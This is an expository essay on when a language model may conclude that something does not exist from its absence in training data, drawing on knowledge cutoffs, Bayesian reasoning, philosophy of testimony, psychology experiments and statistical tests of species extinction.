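# When a language model may conclude that something does not exist from its absence in training data

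## What silence in the training data can mean

A large language model is a program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large collection of writing, its training data. The developer stops adding to that collection at some date, then trains and releases the model, and people ask it questions for months or years afterward. Some of those questions are about products, papers, people or events the model has no information about. It still has to reply, and one possible reply is a non-existence claim, a statement that the thing does not exist.

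Suppose that in late October 2026 someone asks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 how thick the iPhone Duo is when folded, and the model cannot search the web. Apple (2026) introduced the iPhone Duo, its first folding phone, on 9 September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that it would go on sale on 23 October. The model's training data ends in June, according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). If the model replied that Apple makes no such phone, the reply would be consistent with its training data but wrong. If the user had made the name up, the same reply would be right, even though the model would have the same evidence.

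### Training data and its two dates

Developers describe their training data only in outline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The text comes from the public web archive Common Crawl, OpenAI's own web crawler, partner organisations, users of its products, professionals hired to write examples, and earlier OpenAI models. The crawler respects sites that opt out and is not designed to get past paywalls or passwords. Filters for quality and safety then remove some of what it collects. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar mixture for its Claude models and cleans the data by removing duplicates and running automatic classifiers. Text about a real thing can be left out at any of these steps, however old the thing is.

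The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains nothing, or almost nothing. The developer page for the same model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, states a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but according to the European disclosure, the crawler ran until about May and some data was collected as late as 6 August. A stated date may also refer only to pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from bulk text, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). After that phase, developers collect people's ratings of model answers, which can leak a little information about later events. The release date is the only firm upper limit on what the model itself has learned.

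Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is the date the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is "the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reliable date is August 2025 and the data runs to January 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates are February and July 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that people go on writing about an event long after it happens, so data that ends in July contains much less about June than data that ends a year later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but similarly warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025.

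When a developer gives only one date for a model, readers may not be able to tell whether it is the end of the training data or the reliable date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for the general public, gives the end of the data for Haiku 4.5 (July 2025) but the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 (August 2025). The page describes both as the date up to which the model "was trained on data".

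The difference shows up in models' answers. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that became public that month, and gave them to models that could not search the web. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on questions from January 2025 and 27.2% on those from February 2025, and its accuracy stayed lower afterwards. It had thus learned little from the last five months of its training data, at least about facts of this kind. The exact month is uncertain, because when the researchers resampled the questions, the drop mostly fell between July 2024 and April 2025. Haiku 5.5, a newer model, has June 2026 as both of its official dates, but its accuracy began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low level only in June 2026.

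A stated cutoff is better read as the end of a gradual decline in coverage. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a given subject is current, may be much earlier than the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the gap at nearly a year for one OpenAI model. The effective cutoff can also fall somewhat later than the stated date, as Li and colleagues found for two other models.

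### Four states that look alike

When a model retrieves nothing for a name, one possible reason is that the thing never existed. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names of this kind by recombining parts of real ones, such as a holiday called "Octave of Florian" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They then searched 3.4 billion documents and discarded every name that appeared in them. The remaining names were, strictly, only unattested, meaning absent from those documents. Jung and Gonen treat this as a reasonable stand-in for non-existence, reasoning that real terms and named things tend to leave a written record somewhere.

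For most published terms that is probably fair. But a thing can be real without any training text mentioning it, such as a village festival advertised only on a paper poster, a program that one company uses internally, or a report behind a paywall. Searching the text harder cannot distinguish these from the Octave of Florian, because the text mentions none of them.

The training data may also mention a thing that the model cannot recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which went from the answer back to the subject. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed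 to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without step-by-step reasoning and 11–12% when they reasoned first.

Finally, the thing may have appeared after the cutoff, like the iPhone Duo.

These cases call for different remedies. More training text would help with the unmentioned festival, and more reasoning may help the model recall the fact it has stored but failed to retrieve. Only a web search, a note from the developer or a later model will help with the new phone. Denying that something exists is correct only for the invented name, and the user cannot tell from the wording of the denial which case applies.

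### False denial and false affirmation

A false denial is a statement that a real thing does not exist. If a model tells an iPhone Duo owner that the phone does not exist, the owner loses a little time and probably some trust in the model. Users who cannot check are worse off. A student may delete a genuine reference, or a patient may mistake a newly approved medicine for a fraud. The denial also harms the people who made or discovered the new thing, because it reaches those who were already interested in it. Developers have begun instructing models to avoid this error. The standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, describe a government-ordered suspension of two Anthropic models that took place after Opus 5's training data ended, and state that the model does not deny the suspension happened.

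False affirmation is the opposite mistake, in which a model treats an invented thing as real. Jung and Gonen made up names such as "Airsicol", from medical terms, and "reversion nullius", from legal ones. A model that explains what Airsicol treats has fabricated medical information, which a doctor might use to treat a patient. They single out healthcare and law as fields where plausible but ungrounded answers carry greater risk.

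A model can easily eliminate either error by accepting the other. If it denied every unfamiliar name, it would never affirm an invented one, but it would be wrong about every new phone. It can avoid both errors by abstaining, which means saying that it does not know, doubting the premise or asking for more information. Abstaining has a drawback when the evidence against a thing's existence is strong, because a user who has picked up a fake drug name needs to hear that it is fake. How firmly a model should deny something therefore depends on how likely the thing is to exist, given that the model has no record of it.

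### The basic rule

Two quantities settle that probability. The base rate, p, is how probable it is that a thing of this kind exists before anyone considers the model's silence. The detection probability, d, is the probability that the model would know of the thing if it existed before the cutoff. (For something that appeared later, the corresponding value is zero.)

If the thing exists, the model is silent with probability 1 − d. If it does not exist, the model is silent for certain, or nearly so: fiction and rumour do put some unreal things into training data, and the simple version of the rule ignores them. Silence can therefore arise with the thing existing, which has probability p(1 − d), or without it, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the share of the total that belongs to existence:

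P(exists | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Take p = 0.5, so that the thing was as likely as not to exist.

| Detection probability d | Calculation | Probability that the thing exists, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.5) | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) | 0.5 |

If d is 0.99, the model would almost certainly have known, and a denial will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If d is 0.5, a denial will be wrong one time in three. If d is 0, the probability stays at its starting value of 0.5.

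The same rule is simpler in terms of odds, because silence multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − d. When d is 0, the multiplier is 1, so silence leaves the odds unchanged whatever the value of p. Anything released after the cutoff has a d of 0, so the model's silence about the iPhone Duo is no evidence about whether the phone is real. A model might still have grounds to doubt an unfamiliar name, say because it is absurd or breaks a company's naming habits, but those grounds are part of p.

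The base rate, p, needs as careful an estimate as d. Someone who asks how thick a phone is when folded has usually seen the phone somewhere, and that alone should raise p well above 0.5. For a denial to be right 95% of the time, d must be at least about 0.947 when p is 0.5, and at least about 0.994 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.9, a model that would know of 99 in every 100 such things still has an 8% chance of being wrong when it denies that one exists.

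In practice, questions seldom include a release date. Someone who knows that Apple first announced the Duo in September can set d to 0, but the model is given only a name. It can still calculate how much time its data does not cover if it is given the end date of its reliable knowledge and the current date. Willison quotes the part of Fable 5.1's instructions that supplies both. Using that uncovered period properly requires a third hypothesis, that the thing exists but appeared after the cutoff.

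### Coverage and recall

Detection can fail at two points, so d is a product:

d = coverage × recall

Coverage is the share of real things of a given kind that the training data mentions. Recall is the probability that a model can report a thing its training data mentions. The product of the two is d, so if coverage is 0.6 and recall is 0.9, d is 0.54. This means d cannot be higher than either factor. A model with perfect recall of data that mentions 60% of village festivals would still have a d of 0.6.

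The Wikipedia experiment gives a rough estimate of recall if we assume that the articles were in the training data, which sets coverage at 1. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those, for an overall recall of about 0.60. For the most-read fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%, or about 0.84 overall. When the model reasoned before answering, overall recall rose to roughly 0.79 and 0.95. With p at 0.5, the formula gives a 29% chance that the thing is real despite the silence if recall is 0.60, and about a 5% chance if recall is 0.95.

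These values probably understate how well a model can tell that a thing exists. The test required correct answers to four questions about a specific fact, whereas recognising a name takes less knowledge, and the same models did better on reverse questions when they could pick the answer from a list. The gap between well-read and little-read pages matters more here than the exact values, because it means that d varies with how well known a thing is, even among things that have a Wikipedia article. A model that estimates d from famous phones and applies it to village festivals will make unjustified denials.

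Several fields supply evidence on these quantities. Psychologists and philosophers of history have studied when people may treat silence as evidence, that is, when 1 − d is small. Biologists use the dates of past sightings to estimate how strongly a gap in sightings suggests that a species is extinct, and search theory relates d to search effort. For language models, measurements of training data bear on coverage and effective cutoffs. Tests with invented, rare and newly released things bear on recall and on how often each error occurs, and research on models' internal workings bears on whether an unfamiliar name leaves a signal that a model could use. Reports from deployed systems show how false denials affect users. Counts of how many new phones, papers and programs appear each month help to set p and give the probability that a thing is too new to appear in the training data.

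## When silence supports a denial: the philosophical conditions and experiments on people

People reason from silence every day. They don't check each morning that the Eiffel Tower is standing, because newspapers would report its collapse. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, an opinion piece from August 2022, calls this the "no news shortcut" and describes a friend who misapplied it. When Goldberg mentioned that extreme poverty had fallen sharply across the world in twenty years, the friend denied it, reasoning that he would have heard. The fall was real, but journalists had written little about it. In the terms of the basic rule, the friend had overestimated d, the probability that he would know of the fall if it were real.

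### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg had worked out the theory in an earlier book, *Relying on Others* (2010). It concerns beliefs that rest on the thought "if that were true I would have heard about it by now". Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, gives some everyday cases. Someone who has had the radio on for twenty minutes can conclude that there is no protest in the city centre. Someone who met the office gossip yesterday can conclude that no colleague has lost a job in the past few days. According to Palermos, Goldberg considers five conditions jointly sufficient for such a belief to count as knowledge:

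1. Source existence: some group in the person's community tends to report on matters of this kind.
2. Reliable coverage: the group reliably finds out the truth about these matters and publishes it.
3. Sufficient interval: the group has had enough time to discover the thing and report it.
4. Silence: the person has in fact met no such report.
5. Receptivity: if the group had reported the thing, the person would have come across the report.

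Goldberg wrote these conditions for people, but they apply easily to a language model if the "community" is everyone whose writing could enter the training data. The table shows how they apply to four cases: the iPhone Duo; a phone announced a few weeks before the training data ended; a village festival advertised only on a paper poster; and an obscure fact that the model has stored but cannot recall.

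| Condition | iPhone Duo | Phone announced just before the cutoff | Festival with only a poster | Stored fact the model cannot recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Reliable coverage | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Sufficient interval | Holds | Fails | More time would not help | Holds |
| Silence | Holds | Holds, or nearly | Holds | Fails |
| Receptivity | Fails | Holds | No report to receive | Holds |

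Journalists covered the Duo as soon as Apple introduced it, so by late October anyone who followed the news would have heard of it. These reports could not reach the model because they were written after its cutoff. Receptivity therefore fails for things that appear after the cutoff. It can also fail for older things if every report of them is behind a paywall or on a site that blocks the developer's crawler.

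The interval was too short for a phone announced just before the cutoff, because most people who would eventually write about it had not yet done so.

Obscure things fail an earlier condition in the list. Nobody writes about the festival, so a later training cutoff would not make the model's silence about it any more informative.

The silence condition requires that a person never received a report, but they can only check whether they remember one. The gap between receiving a report and remembering it hardly matters for dramatic news, but it can be large for a model, as the Wikipedia experiment showed.

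Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, limits the beliefs that meet all five conditions to matters that the media would report widely and quickly. He imagines a video claiming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, instead of the accepted 2.5 to 4. The lack of news coverage gives a viewer no grounds to dismiss the claim, since so small a revision would attract no attention. The same is true of a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. Levy does not think this limit makes coverage much less important, because coverage still protects the broad beliefs on which people base decisions and public policy. The limit matters more for a language model, whose users often ask about a particular paper, a minor product or a local firm.

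Levy also points out that coverage depends on facts outside the person's head. Someone who wrongly assumes that the news covers a topic may feel as justified as someone who assumes it rightly. For example, if a user had asked Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 July 2026 whether Apple had announced an iPhone Duo, a denial would have been correct. By late October the same denial would have been false, although the model had not changed.

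Goldberg holds that two internally identical people can differ in how reliable their coverage-supported beliefs are, because one lives in a community with better coverage. Palermos replies that if both are reliable, they must differ internally, since each needs expectations that fit the local coverage. Both points apply to the phone example. The model's reliability fell while the model stayed the same, as Goldberg would expect. To be reliable in October as well as in July, the model would need a different expectation, such as "if Apple had announced that before June, I would know". It can form that expectation only if it has some idea of today's date.

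Kallestrup (2016) argues in *Knowing from not knowing* that reasoning from ignorance can give knowledge when one knows independently that one would have known. "I have never heard of this phone, so phones like this must not exist, so I would have heard of one" is circular. The model needs a separate reason to expect that it would have heard of the phone if it existed, such as a test of how many real phones it recognises.

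### How far a report has to spread

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge Goldberg's first three conditions into one, which they call the Epistemic Coverage Condition. They word it so that the source need not be a person. The source only has to track whether something is the case and make evidence of it available, as eyesight does, so a large body of text can count as one.

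They then ask how good a source must be for its silence to justify a denial. They answer with the Evidential Equivalence Schema, which requires that, for a high proportion of claims p, a person who relies on the source has evidence for p if and only if p is true.

1. By the schema, if p is true, the person has evidence for p.
2. So if the person has no evidence for p, p is false.
3. The schema also covers the claim that p is false. If p is false, the person has evidence that it is false.
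4. So whenever the person lacks evidence for p, they have evidence that p is false.

Pedersen and Kallestrup conclude that, with such a source, the absence of enough evidence to justify believing p is itself enough evidence to justify believing that p is false. This conflicts with the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The argument depends mostly on the first step, which amounts to claiming that d is close to 1. A model cannot take that for granted. The "high proportion" also has to be high for the kind of thing in question. Suppose that a model would have learned of 99% of 900 widely sold phones and 20% of 100 village festivals. It would have learned of about 91% of the whole thousand, but its silence about a festival would still be very weak evidence that the festival didn't exist.

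The philosopher Axel Gelfert adds a condition he calls epistemic penetration, which requires evidence to spread beyond the source that first picked it up. Most newspaper readers, for example, depend on a chain in which the reporter who saw an event informs a global news agency, which supplies a national agency, which supplies the newspaper. If the chain breaks anywhere, readers don't hear about the event, even though someone reported it. In a note, Pedersen and Kallestrup agree that this spread is necessary, but they think their own condition already implies it.

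The number of pages that mention something matters a great deal, because any single page may be missing from the training data. Suppose each page about a product has a 30% chance of surviving the developer's crawling and filtering. If pages drop out independently, a product with ten pages has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of appearing in the data. In practice, pages often drop out together. If all ten were published after the training cutoff, the chance is zero, and more pages published after the cutoff would not raise it.

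### Weak evidence and selection effects

The slogan about absence of evidence holds up better when the question is how strong the evidence is. Pedersen and Kallestrup cite a 2009 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which uses the Law of Likelihood. According to this principle, an observation favours one hypothesis over another exactly when it was more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the observation favours the first.

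The basic rule assumed that a model is always silent about things that do not exist. Dropping that assumption requires one more quantity. Let f be the probability that the model would "know" of a thing even though it does not exist, because of a hoax, a rumour or a mistake. Mistakes of this kind do happen. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel*, a German news magazine, published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was alive. Silence then has probability 1 − d if the thing exists and 1 − f if it does not, so it multiplies the odds of existence by

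(1 − d) / (1 − f)

The multiplier is below 1 exactly when d is greater than f. Silence is therefore evidence against a thing's existence whenever the model would be more likely to have information about it if it existed than if it did not. This condition is very easy to meet, but the evidence is very weak when d is only slightly greater than f.

Sober's example is a fossil that is intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, so failing to find one is evidence that they do not. It is only weak evidence, because few animals fossilise and palaeontologists find only some of those that do. Suppose the chance of a find is 2% if the species share an ancestor and 0.02% if they do not. A find would multiply the odds of common ancestry by 100. Failing to find one would multiply them by about 0.98, which would reduce a probability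 of 50% to 49.5%.

Many obscure things are like that fossil. If a model would recall only one in fifty plumbers' websites, its failure to recall a particular plumber is technically evidence that the plumber doesn't exist, but it should have almost no effect on the answer.

In unusual cases f can be greater than d. People write at length about famous hoaxes and hardly at all about most real local legends, recipes or clubs. Suppose a model had information about 60% of the invented things in some category, because debunkers had written about them, and only 30% of the real ones. The multiplier would be 0.7 / 0.4, or 1.75, so the model's lack of information about a thing would make it more likely to be real.

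In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer draws on geology to challenge the probabilistic view that absence counts as evidence when one would strongly have expected to find something. He observes that researchers who study the distant past seldom expect to find any particular piece of evidence, yet they do appeal to its absence. He argues that these appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions on which the main hypothesis depends. As stated, the objection does not apply to the Law of Likelihood, which requires only that a find was more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. But Brewer is right that a number such as 0.98 does not settle what to do next. When a user mentions a phone that a model does not recognize, the sensible next step is to consider other reasons why the phone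 might be missing from the training data. The company may have launched it recently, or the user may have the name slightly wrong.

Sober also warns about selection effects, which arise when the way someone gathers observations influences what they can observe. In the standard example, a fishing net has mesh wide enough for small fish to escape. A catch without small fish is then no evidence that the lake has none, because the catch would look the same either way. A training cutoff similarly keeps newer things out of a model's data.

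A less obvious selection effect can bias a model's estimate of its own coverage. Suppose a model estimates d by listing every phone it can name and counting how many it recognizes. It will recognize all of them, because phones it has never encountered cannot get onto the list. A fair estimate needs a list compiled by someone else without regard to which phones the model recognizes, such as a manufacturer's catalogue.

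### The historian's argument from silence

Historians face a similar problem, because most of what people wrote is lost. When a surviving document omits an event that a reader would expect it to mention, a historian may conclude that the event did not happen. The philosopher John Lange analysed this "argument from silence" in 1966. The argument requires that the document omits the event, that its author meant to list every event of that kind, and that the author would not have overlooked this one.

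Pliny the Younger's account of Vesuvius does not meet the second of these conditions. He watched the eruption in AD 79 and described it in two letters to the historian Tacitus, but he did not mention that Pompeii and Herculaneum were destroyed. Tacitus had asked how Pliny's uncle died, so Pliny had no reason to list the ruined towns. Timothy McGrew, who analyzed the argument from silence in terms of probability in 2014, used omissions like this one to show that a writer's silence about a major event is often weak evidence that it didn't happen.

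Historians can be wrong about what a source should have mentioned. Most of the Great Wall that tourists visit today dates from the Ming dynasty, which began more than forty years after Marco Polo's death. Some readers have taken his silence about the wall as a sign that he never reached China, but they were expecting him to describe something that was largely not there yet. A model makes much the same mistake if its training data doesn't mention a phone launched three months after the data ended, and it concludes that the phone does not exist.

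Lange's condition about the author's intention is hard to apply to training data as a whole, because nobody who assembled it meant to list every phone, paper or festival. But some documents in it are meant to be complete, such as a railway timetable that lists every stop or a parliament's website that lists every member. A model can deny that something exists much more firmly when such a list omits it than when the training data merely doesn't mention it.

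### Closed and open worlds

In 1978 Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false if it is not in a database and does not follow from the database's contents. This saves a great deal of space, because a railway company can store the places where a train stops and leave out the thousands where it does not. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, borrow an example from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. If the timetable for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there.

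Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is treated as unknown, which is often safer. If a patient's file contains no entry for a penicillin allergy, the patient counts as not allergic under the closed-world assumption, although perhaps nobody ever asked.

Many sources are complete for some classes of facts but not others, so a designer may declare a source complete for only some classes. A university's database might include every enrolled student but only the research papers that staff remembered to submit. The university could then safely use a missing record to deny that someone is a student, but not to deny that one of its professors wrote a certain paper.

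*Arguing from Ignorance*, a textbook chapter, gives two conditions for an argument from ignorance to be reasonable: a closed-world assumption and an extensive search. For a language model, these correspond roughly to complete coverage and reliable recall. The chapter argues that critics who reject all such arguments apply a standard of knowledge that no real person could meet.

Closure can also be partial. Hahn and colleagues describe an office picnic whose organiser, asked whether Smith is coming, answers that Smith has not said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, his answer is no evidence either way. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the share of people who have replied. Suppose that Smith was as likely to come as not, and that a fraction r of the staff has replied, both among those coming and among those staying away. If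 Smith were staying away, the organiser would have heard so with probability r, which plays the same role here as d. The probability that he is coming is therefore 1 / (2 − r), which is 0.5 when nobody has replied, 0.67 when half have, and 0.91 when nine in ten have.

A model's training data should cover every member state of the United Nations, because encyclopaedias, governments and schoolbooks repeat the full list. New members are also rare, and only Montenegro and South Sudan joined between 2006 and 2025. If a model finds no trace of a supposed member state, it can deny that the state was a member at the training cutoff, and the state is unlikely to have joined since.

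Research papers are an open class. Anyone can post one, no index lists them all, and many have few readers, so a model's failure to recognise a title is only weak evidence that the paper does not exist. The model can sometimes reach a firmer conclusion by narrowing the class. If a user says the paper appeared in a particular issue of a journal, and the model can recall that issue's complete table of contents, the issue is a closed world. If the paper is not listed, the model can deny that it appeared in that issue, though it may have appeared elsewhere.

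### Experiments on lack of knowledge

People seem to reason this way even when nobody has taught them the rules. *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (Collins, Warnock and colleagues, 1975) describes the "lack-of-knowledge inference", in which a person takes a failure to remember something as a sign that it is false. In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, Gentner and Collins (1981) give the example of a man they asked in an interview whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because "it's not something that one would forget".

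Gentner and Collins suspected that two things make this inference stronger: how memorable the event would have been and how much the person knows about the subject. They gave 14 undergraduates short scenarios about other people and asked them to rate how likely something was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had also seen a robin, which is memorable, or a wren, which is less so. In some versions, the students learned that she did not remember seeing the bird, and they rated the chance that she had seen it and forgotten. The niece knew a lot about birds in some versions and very little in others. The ten scenarios covered subjects from zoo animals to a burglary.

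The students' average rating fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the person in the story had no memory of the thing. They gave much more weight to an expert's lack of memory than to a novice's, with average ratings of −1.46 for experts and −0.10, about neutral, for novices. Their ratings also depended on how memorable the thing was.

| Item | Rating without information about memory | Rating when the person did not remember it | Change |
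|---|---|---|---|
| More memorable | 2.39 | −0.97 | −3.36 |
| Less memorable | 0.12 | −0.59 | −0.71 |

Having no memory of a memorable thing lowered the ratings nearly five times as much as having no memory of a less memorable one. Yet the two final ratings, −0.97 and −0.59, did not differ significantly. The basic rule can give this result even when people take memorability into account. The students thought the memorable things were more likely to have happened, and that higher base rate partly offsets the stronger evidence. If a zoo visitor had a 90% chance of seeing an elephant and would remember it 95% of the time, having no memory of an elephant would leave a 31% chance that they saw one. If the chances of seeing a lynx and of remembering it were both 50%, having no memory of a lynx would leave a 33% chance that they saw one.

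Gentner and Collins also tested how people decide that they know a subject well enough to treat a failure to recall something as evidence that it is false. One idea was that people notice how many similar facts come to mind. Someone who can recall many birds would then trust a failure to recall a robin more than someone who can recall only two. A second experiment, again with 14 students, varied how many similar items the person in the story had experienced or could remember, and its results ruled the idea out. Both experiments were small, and the students judged the memories of people in stories, so the results are weaker evidence about how people judge their own memories.

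Two memory studies that Gentner and Collins summarise come closer to that. Brown, Lewis and Monk (1977) gave people lists of words to learn and then tested their recognition of them. People rejected new words more confidently when the words were memorable, apparently reasoning that they would have remembered them. Brewer and Treyens (1981) asked people what they had seen in a room. People were most confident in rejecting absent objects that would have been most noticeable. Their confidence was generally justified, because they did remember noticeable objects better.

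### Experiments on arguments from ignorance

A second group of experiments tests how convincing people find arguments based on missing evidence. Logic textbooks usually treat the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't". Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the form of the argument is acceptable and the textbook examples are weak instances of it. "This drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects" is a strong argument if many good trials looked for side effects, and a weak one if nobody tested the drug.

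Researchers compared a single study with fifty in invented dialogues about whether a claim was true. As their theory predicts, people found the argument more convincing with fifty. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and each trial would reveal a toxic drug 20% of the time. After one trial that finds no toxicity, the chance that the drug is toxic is still 44%. After fifty independent trials with the same result, it is about 1 in 70,000. If all fifty have the same gap, such as leaving out older patients, the later trials add much less evidence.

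Oaksford and Hahn also varied how strongly a character in the dialogue already believed the conclusion. People rated the argument as more convincing when the character's initial belief was stronger, which is again consistent with Bayes' theorem. People also rated a positive argument ("the drug is toxic because we saw a toxic effect") as more convincing than the matching negative one.

That preference for positive evidence is often reasonable. Suppose a model recognises 80% of real names and mistakenly "recognises" 5% of invented ones, and half of the names it meets are real. A name it recognises is real 94% of the time, while a name it doesn't recognise is invented only 83% of the time. Hahn and colleagues show that, with even odds, positive evidence is more trustworthy than negative evidence whenever a test correctly identifies a higher proportion of negative cases than of positive ones,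 provided that the two proportions add up to more than 1.

In the first of their own experiments, Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport. The participants rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. The reliability of the source had by far the largest effect, with a mean rating of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones, such as passers-by in a television street interview. The mean was 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones. It was 4.47 when the character was already "fairly convinced" of the claim and 4.32 when the character only "sort of believed" it. The experiment bears only indirectly on silence, because the negative arguments supported a negative conclusion, for instance that privatisation is not beneficial, and none of them involved someone searching and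 finding nothing.

The second experiment tested arguments from silence directly. Hahn and colleagues chose four sources that people would expect to differ in completeness: a library catalogue, a train timetable, a hospital's medical notes and a newspaper archive. They gave 72 undergraduates one argument about each. Some arguments concluded that a claim was false because the source didn't state it, for example that two countries had no secret treaty because no article reported one. Others concluded that a claim was true because the source didn't deny it, as in the ghost example.

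The pattern of ratings changed with the source, but people always found silence less convincing than an explicit positive statement. They gave some weight to the ghost-like arguments, with a mean rating of 3.36, and for the library catalogue they rated them higher than the ordinary kind. Students were more willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent (6.16) than that it was missing because the catalogue did not list it as present (4.0). Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, later extended the approach to other textbook fallacies, including begging the question, and argued that their strength also depends on their content.

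People's judgments thus shift in the direction the norm requires. They give silence more weight when the missing thing would have been memorable, when the person who doesn't know of it is an expert, and when more studies have found nothing. They also take prior belief into account. It is much less clear whether they give silence the right amount of weight, because a rating from 0 to 10 is not a probability and the experimenters had no true answers to compare the ratings with.

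People seem to go wrong more often in judging how good their sources are. Goldberg's friend reasoned correctly from a false assumption about what his newspapers covered. Goldberg thinks this is common, and cites early evidence from the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla that selective news coverage strengthens people's existing political beliefs. He suggests that a loyal Fox News viewer may dismiss accurate reports about climate change because Fox has not carried them. Local news creates the same risk, since many people still expect the coverage they had before so many local newspapers closed.

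## Statistical inference from sighting records of possibly extinct species

Almost nobody witnesses the death of the last animal of a species, so biologists often have to infer extinction from little more than the sighting record, a list of the dates on which people observed the species. A sighting may be a museum specimen, a photograph, a footprint or somebody's account. For a long time biologists applied fixed rules, such as declaring a species extinct after 50 years without a sighting. *Missing and presumed lost* (Smith and Solow, 2011) gives the cautionary example of the coelacanth, a fish that went unrecorded for all of human history until someone found a living one in 1938.

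Fifty years without a sighting is strong evidence of extinction for an animal that people used to see every spring, but weak evidence for one they saw twice a century. A better rule has to compare the time since the last sighting with how often people saw the species before then.

### Solow's test

The statistician Andrew Solow published such a rule in 1993. *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* (McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, 2024) reviews it and the many methods that grew out of it. Suppose people could have seen a species at any time during a period of length T, and they saw it n times, most recently at time t. The rule assumes that sightings occur independently and at a constant rate while the species survives.

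1. If the species survived to the end of the period, each sighting was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T.
2. The chance that a particular sighting fell no later than t is therefore t/T.
3. The sightings are independent, so the chance that all n of them fell no later than t is:

p = (t/T)ⁿ

This is a p-value, the probability of a last sighting at least this early if the species is still alive. It does not depend on the sighting rate, because the calculation takes the number of sightings as given.

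If a species was sighted ten times over 60 years, most recently in year 40, the p-value is (40/60)¹⁰, or 0.017, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. The p-value reaches that threshold in year t / 0.05^(1/n), where t is the year of the last sighting and n is the number of sightings. In this example, that is year 54. With only two sightings, the last also in year 40, it would be year 179.

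### Why the p-value is not the chance of survival

A p-value of 0.017 does not mean that the species has a 1.7% chance of being alive, because that chance also depends on how plausible survival was beforehand and on how well extinction explains the record. Solow's Bayes factor accounts for how well extinction explains the record by dividing the probability of the record if the species survives by its probability if the species is extinct.

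Suppose the species died out at some time s after the last sighting. The n sightings then had to fit into a period of length s instead of T, which makes any particular set of dates (T/s)ⁿ times as probable as it would be under survival. Since nobody knows s, Solow treats every extinction date between 0 and T as equally likely and takes the average. Dates before t contribute zero, because someone saw the species alive at t. The average comes to [(T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1] / (n − 1), and the Bayes factor for survival is its inverse:

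B = (n − 1) / [(T/t)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1]

For the ten sightings, B is 9 / (1.5⁹ − 1), or 0.24. If survival and extinction were equally likely at the outset, the probability of survival is 0.24 / 1.24, or about 0.19, which is eleven times the p-value.

The p-value is so much lower because it does not account for extinction. It only shows that a gap this long would be unusual for a living species. Extinction in year 41 would make the record 45 times as probable as survival does, but extinction in year 58 would make it only 1.4 times as probable, and extinction before year 40 is impossible. Averaged over all the dates, extinction makes the record only about four times as probable as survival does. The p-value also includes the chance of a last sighting before year 40, which did not happen and would have been stronger evidence of extinction.

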